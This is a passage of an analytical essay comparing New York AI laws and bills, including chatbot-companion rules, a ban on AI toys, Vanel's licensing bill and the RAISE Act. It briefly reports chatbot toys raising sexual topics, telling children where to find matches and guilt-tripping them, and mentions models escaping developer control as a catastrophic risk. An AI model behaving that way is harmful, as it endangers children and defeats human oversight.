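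State Senator Kristen Gonzalez's office claimed credit for the law on the day it was enacted. New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (2025) says the budget included provisions from two of her bills, S5668 and S934, which she first introduced in the 2024 session. It does not mention Vanel. The claim is reasonable, since she was working on chatbot liability before Vanel introduced A6767, and his office said early in 2025 that they were working together on the new legislation.

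Vanel deserves some credit too. A6767 and Article 47 match too closely to be a coincidence, though both could have come from a shared draft. A6767 begins with the heading "Part" and a blank, as sections of a budget bill do, which suggests that its drafters had the budget in mind. Hochul also has a claim to credit, as her spokesperson later said that the governor had first proposed chatbot guardrails in 2025.

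### Should research come first?

A month after the budget passed, Vanel joined an Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) webinar on regulating human-AI relationships. ITIF's event page, *Should Policymakers Regulate Human-AI Relationships?* (2025), raises the questions of whether AI companions should have to enforce healthy boundaries and whether companies should be free to exploit users' psychological vulnerabilities for profit.

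Vanel said he first learned about companions from a South Korean company that was testing one with older people in New York, according to Route Fifty's *'More research needed' on regulating human and AI relationships*. The death of Sewell Setzer III, the boy in the Florida lawsuit, made him look at the risks. He told the panel that "regulations won't address everything." He said that parents and older people needed education about companions, and that the state should fund organizations that could reach people the government could not.

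Melodi Dinçer of the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal advocacy group, called for much more research on how young people form attachments and learn to communicate, and on how relationships with chatbots differ from those with people. Dinçer also thought regulating the companies might be easier than regulating particular companion products.

Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology nonprofit, was more worried about regulating badly. He said that people can use a general chatbot as a companion even if its maker never intended that, so lawmakers will struggle to decide which products to cover. He compared AI to electricity and asked what would have happened if early users had needed paperwork or an age check before plugging in an appliance.

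Route Fifty cited a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that found emotional engagement with ChatGPT was rare. But ChatGPT has so many users that even a small share of them can be a lot of people, and the finding may not apply to Character.AI, where the characters are the attraction.

The case for waiting is stronger for some rules than for others. Legislators can decide that a chatbot should refer a suicidal user to a hotline without a long study of attachment. Whether a teenager should be able to have a chatbot as a friend is a harder question, and better research could change the answer. Barkley's comparison with electricity also works less well against Article 47, which puts duties on companies and none on users, much as governments regulate wiring and appliances. His point about definitions is stronger, as the exemption for general-purpose assistants shows.

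### The 2026 laws on chatbots and toys

On June 5, 2026, the New York Assembly unanimously passed A10379, a bill on chatbots and minors that had cleared the Senate earlier that week. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, who had also sponsored the RAISE Act, cited the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blames his conversations with ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). As a general-purpose assistant, ChatGPT may fall outside Article 47.

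Hochul signed the bill on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots' interactions with anyone under 18. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that a chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is a real person or has emotions, use flattery, encourage secrecy, or send sexually explicit material. A6767 did not prohibit the last of these.

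The law also requires the age checks that Barkley had warned about. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer more than one way to verify age, including one that does not rely on government identification, and must delete the age data afterward. The attorney general will enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Gonzalez carried the bill in the Senate, so she and Bores, not Vanel, were its lead sponsors.

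The Business Council of New York State argued that the bill defined chatbots too broadly and would in effect keep minors from using increasingly essential tools. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, made a narrower criticism, telling LaCasse that it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ended and prohibited behavior began. The ban on flattery is a good example, because it could cover a homework helper that praises a correct answer, as a good teacher would.

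On November 24, 2026, Hochul signed Assemblymember Rebecca Kassay's bill banning AI chatbot toys for five years. According to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026), the ban covers toys with built-in, internet-connected chatbots. Hughes (2026) reports in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* that companies may not make, distribute or sell such toys for children 12 and under, and violations can cost up to $15,000 a day. The ban starts after 90 days, too late for the holiday season.

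Earlier that month, the U.S. Public Interest Research Group had reported that some chatbot toys discussed sexually explicit topics, told children where to find matches, and acted upset when a child had to leave. Their safety limits also weakened during long conversations. Willard and Campbell (2026), in *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*, note that Hochul had vetoed another AI bill that year before signing the toy ban.

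The ban is much stricter than A6767, which would have let companies sell companions with the required safeguards to anyone. There is a good case for treating toys differently, since a small child can't make much use of a notice that a talking bear is a computer program. The ban runs through 2031, which gives researchers time to study how children respond to these toys before legislators decide whether to renew it.

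## Vanel's licensing bill compared with the RAISE Act

Vanel's licensing act, A3356, is stricter than his chatbot bill. It would require companies to get the state's permission first and covers far more than chatbots. He introduced it on January 27, 2025, with Jacob Blumencranz, the Republican who had also sponsored the commission bill, and Alicia Hyndman, a fellow Queens Democrat. An earlier version, A8195, had the same sponsors and four parts, according to the New York State Assembly's *A08195 Summary*. A8195 ended the 2023–2024 session in the Science and Technology Committee, where the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8195* (2023) still lists it.

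The bill's text shows what Vanel was willing to propose, which may be more than he expects to pass. He has proposed it twice, so it is probably more than a passing idea. Legislators approved a range of other AI bills in June 2026 (City & State, 2026), but A3356 was still in committee. LegiList's *A 3356* (2025) lists its last action as January 7. The bill will lapse when the session ends this month, and someone would have to reintroduce it.

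### What counts as high risk

The bill starts from a very wide definition of advanced AI, which covers software that autonomously performs functions "traditionally requiring human intelligence." A system is high-risk if it could significantly harm people's liberty, finances, privacy, or physical or mental well-being, or if it has major implications for government, infrastructure or the environment. According to New York State Assembly's *New York Assembly Bill A03356* (2025), ten kinds of system always qualify. They are systems that:

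- cause material harm to people, wildlife or the environment;
- manage or influence health care, including the storage of patient records;
- guide vehicles or aircraft whose failure could be dangerous;
- profile people psychologically, for example to target advertising;
- run or create critical infrastructure, such as water and power supplies;
- affect financial systems, including stock trading and credit scoring;
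- assist or replace human decisions in law enforcement, the courts, the Legislature or any government agency;
- enable advanced surveillance;
- involve autonomous weapons;
- interpret brain activity.

This list includes both AI software for patient records and autonomous weapons. It would arguably also cover Vanel's own experiment, because Auto-GPT helped his office decide what bill to introduce. A system's operator is normally whoever distributes it and controls its development, but for publicly available code the bill treats the hosting platform as the operator. Auto-GPT is open-source, so GitHub, where its developers publish it, could be responsible for it.

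New York's Department of State would run the licensing system. The department registers corporations and licenses barbers and real estate brokers, so it has more experience with licensing than with machine learning. It could subpoena source code and order companies to stop operating a system. It could also suspend a license for up to 30 days without a hearing if there was a substantial risk to the public.

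An advisory council of 16 would comment on the department's rules and give nonbinding advice on licenses. The secretary of state would chair it, joined by 11 other state officials and four people from the AI industry. Universities, unions and consumer groups would have no reserved seats. This is surprising given how much Vanel wanted a mix of outside experts on his proposed state commission.

### Getting and keeping a license

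Most developers could build a high-risk system without a license but would need one before operating it in New York. Developers of autonomous weapons, however, would need a license to build them and would have to notify the secretary before starting.

The licensing test concerns the applicant more than the software. The secretary could refuse a license if the applicant's "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" did not command the community's confidence. New York uses similar language for check cashers. That standard makes sense for a business that handles other people's money, but honest people can still build a dangerous AI system. The bill sets no safety test that the system must pass, though the department could add one in its rules.

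After getting a license, an operator would have to set up an ethics board of at least five people, none of them its officers or directors. Every year the board would have to report on all possible uses of the system, however unlikely, and assess the risks of each. The operator would also have to log every run of the system, keep the logs for ten years, and have a way to shut the system down. Vanel's bill already included this shutdown requirement when Hochul raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch," which Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

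According to the official text published by the New York State Senate, the secretary would periodically examine each system's source code and results, then make binding recommendations. Reviewing results is close to the audits Vanel proposed at NYU, and the bill specifies who would conduct them. This review is probably the bill's best protection against algorithmic discrimination. Source code is less revealing because a machine-learning system's behavior depends heavily on its weights (the numbers it learns in training), which the bill doesn't mention.

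An operator would need written approval to change how its system makes decisions or to add features. The secretary would have 30 business days to answer, with a possible extension of 30 more, and silence would count as approval. A change big enough to create a new version could take 180 business days to review, plus a possible 180-day extension, or about 14 months in all. Minor updates would need no approval, but the bill defines them to include any change meant to improve "performance," so companies would have a strong incentive to call almost any change a minor update.

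The general civil penalty could be as high as the violator's gain or the damage caused, whichever was greater. That could be a very large sum for a popular product, but it might be nothing for a violation that earned no money and caused no harm. The criminal penalties are harshest for letting source code spread so widely that nobody can control it. Doing this deliberately would usually be a class E felony, and doing it negligently a misdemeanor.

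For a financial system, though, even negligence would be a class C felony, which carries up to 15 years in prison. A programmer who carelessly leaked a credit-scoring system could face a longer sentence than one who deliberately published the code that runs a power plant. There is no obvious reason for this difference, and it may result from a reference to the wrong paragraph.

### The ethical code and the ban

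The third part of the bill is a code of nine principles that would bind everyone who develops or operates a high-risk system, with or without a license. Under the code, AI systems "should" respect people's autonomy and privacy, produce equitable outcomes, and always have meaningful human oversight. These aims are reasonable but too vague for a company to know whether it is breaking the law. Equitable lending might mean approving men and women at the same rate, or treating applicants with the same finances alike, and a lender can't always do both.

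The fourth part would ban AI systems that do any of the following:

- manipulate people subliminally in ways likely to cause harm;
- hurt people without a valid law-enforcement or self-defense purpose;
- predict people's behavior and act on the prediction in ways that harm their interests without legal justification;
- obtain or share private data illegally;
- operate as weapons without meaningful human control.

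Under Vanel's bill, knowingly operating a prohibited system would be a class D felony. The secretary could still authorize such a system for the state's own use or under its close supervision, after a public hearing. Anyone ordered to stop would have to comply before challenging the order.

### The RAISE Act and its rewrite

Assemblymember Alex Bores and state Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which both houses passed on June 12, 2025, according to Open States' *S 6953* (2025). PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* records a Senate vote of 58–1. It is unclear how Vanel voted or whether he spoke in the Assembly debate. FastDemocracy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025) did not list him among the Assembly cosponsors two weeks before the bill passed, but more members signed on later,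 and many legislators vote for bills they do not sponsor.

The version that passed was stronger than the current law. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Penalties would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025). MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reports that early drafts required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. The sponsors dropped both protections before the vote.

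Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. But she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and legislators agreed to change it. She signed the chapter amendment, A9449, on March 27, 2026. It replaced the original text, removing the ban on risky releases and cutting the maximum penalties by 90 percent.

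The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The text published by the New York State Senate requires these developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how they test for catastrophic risks, secure their models' weights and respond to incidents.

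A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models.

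The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Smaller developers of frontier models must report incidents too, but the penalties apply only to large developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Injured people cannot sue under the act.

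According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the RAISE Act and receive developers' reports, a job the original bill gave to the attorney general. The office has opened registration, and Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

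The RAISE Act's registration requirement slightly resembles licensing, but the act gives the office no power to reject a company because its model looks dangerous. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to build or operate a frontier model in New York, and it must pay a share of the office's costs. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts.

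### A small lender's credit-scoring model

Suppose a small lender in Buffalo trains a model on its past loans to score new applicants. Under the licensing act, credit scoring would automatically make this a high-risk system. The lender would need a license, a five-person ethics board and ten years of logs. If it found the model was unfairly rejecting women, it might have to wait six weeks, or 12 with an extension, for permission to change how the model made decisions, unless the fix counted as a minor update.

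If the lender bought the software instead, the vendor would probably be the operator. The lender might still need its own license, because the bill bars anyone from operating a high-risk system without one and doesn't define "operating."

Loan applicants would benefit because the state would check the model's results for discrimination. Its reviewers would get the records they needed from the logs.

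The RAISE Act would require nothing of the lender, because its model would use a tiny fraction of the computing power in the act's threshold. Even if the lender used a frontier model to score applicants, the act would not address unfair rejections, because they are not a catastrophic risk. Applicants would have to rely on existing fair-lending law.

### A large laboratory's new model

Under the RAISE Act, a large California laboratory could offer a new frontier model to customers in New York without waiting for approval. It would need a disclosure statement on file and a published safety framework, and would have to publish its risk summaries by the day of release.

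The amended law would not in itself forbid a laboratory from releasing a model that the laboratory's own tests showed could help someone make a biological weapon. The attorney general could seek a penalty if the release broke the laboratory's framework. But the laboratory writes that framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Although the licensing act concerns advanced AI, it has no category for general-purpose models. Its broad definition of high risk would almost certainly cover such a model, since people could use it for anything from medical advice to hacking. A laboratory would need a license to operate the model in New York. The laboratory's ethics board would have to list every possible use, which nobody can do for a model that answers questions on almost any subject. If the department treated the model's successor as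 a new version of the same system, the review could take 14 months, and the successor might be out of date by the end of it.

Vanel's bill would let the state keep a dangerous model from reaching the public, a power the RAISE Act doesn't provide. The bill's effect on models that a laboratory uses only internally is less clear, though an accident with one of those could also be serious. The RAISE Act at least requires reports on the risks of internal use.

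### Should companies need permission first?

The best argument for licensing is that some harms are irreversible. A fine cannot undo deaths, and the state cannot recall source code once it has spread around the world, which is the reason the licensing act's findings give for its ban. The RAISE Act depends on companies to assess their own models and report their own failures, and its maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Under a licensing system, the developer has to persuade the state that a model is safe before releasing it, so the state doesn't have to detect and prove a danger afterward. Governments already require this for new drugs and passenger aircraft, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require it nationally for advanced AI models.

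This is a strong argument for licensing the few models that could cause a catastrophe. It is much weaker for ad targeting or the storage of patient records, where most failures do limited, correctable damage. Broad rules would also spread thin the department's reviewers, who would have to understand medical diagnosis, stock trading and power grids as well as frontier models. Large companies could absorb the cost and delay more easily than new competitors. The bill would adjust its fees for a company's size and risk, but a small lender would need the same five-person ethics board as a large laboratory.

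The licensing act fits poorly with its own findings, which warn against "excessive and burdensome regulations" and call for "non-intrusive safeguards." Automatic approval when the secretary does not answer, and the exemption for minor updates, suggest the drafters took the warning seriously. But regular inspections of a company's source code, and a rule that the company must ask before adding a feature, are hard to describe as non-intrusive. A better bill would keep the reviews of results for lending and similar decisions, and require licenses only for the most dangerous systems.

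### Rules that cross state lines

The licensing act would also add to the kind of patchwork Vanel warned about when he discussed privacy laws. It would direct the Department of State to write rules barring unlicensed high-risk systems from entering New York from other states or leaving New York for them. A Texas hospital could lose access to a New York company's diagnostic software even if Texas had no objection to it. A court might well find that such rules go beyond what the Constitution lets a state do to interstate commerce.

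The RAISE Act also adds to the patchwork. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, while California gives them 15 days, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the result another unique state standard. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that an Illinois law will follow in 2027. But New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* points out, so a developer can write one set of documents for both. New York's office may also let developers meet the incident-reporting rule by following an equivalent federal one.

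Licenses are harder to combine across states than the RAISE Act's requirements. If several states copied Vanel's bill, a company would need approval from each of them to make the same change to its system. Unless it was willing to run different versions in different states, it would have to wait for the slowest state's approval before releasing the change anywhere in the country.
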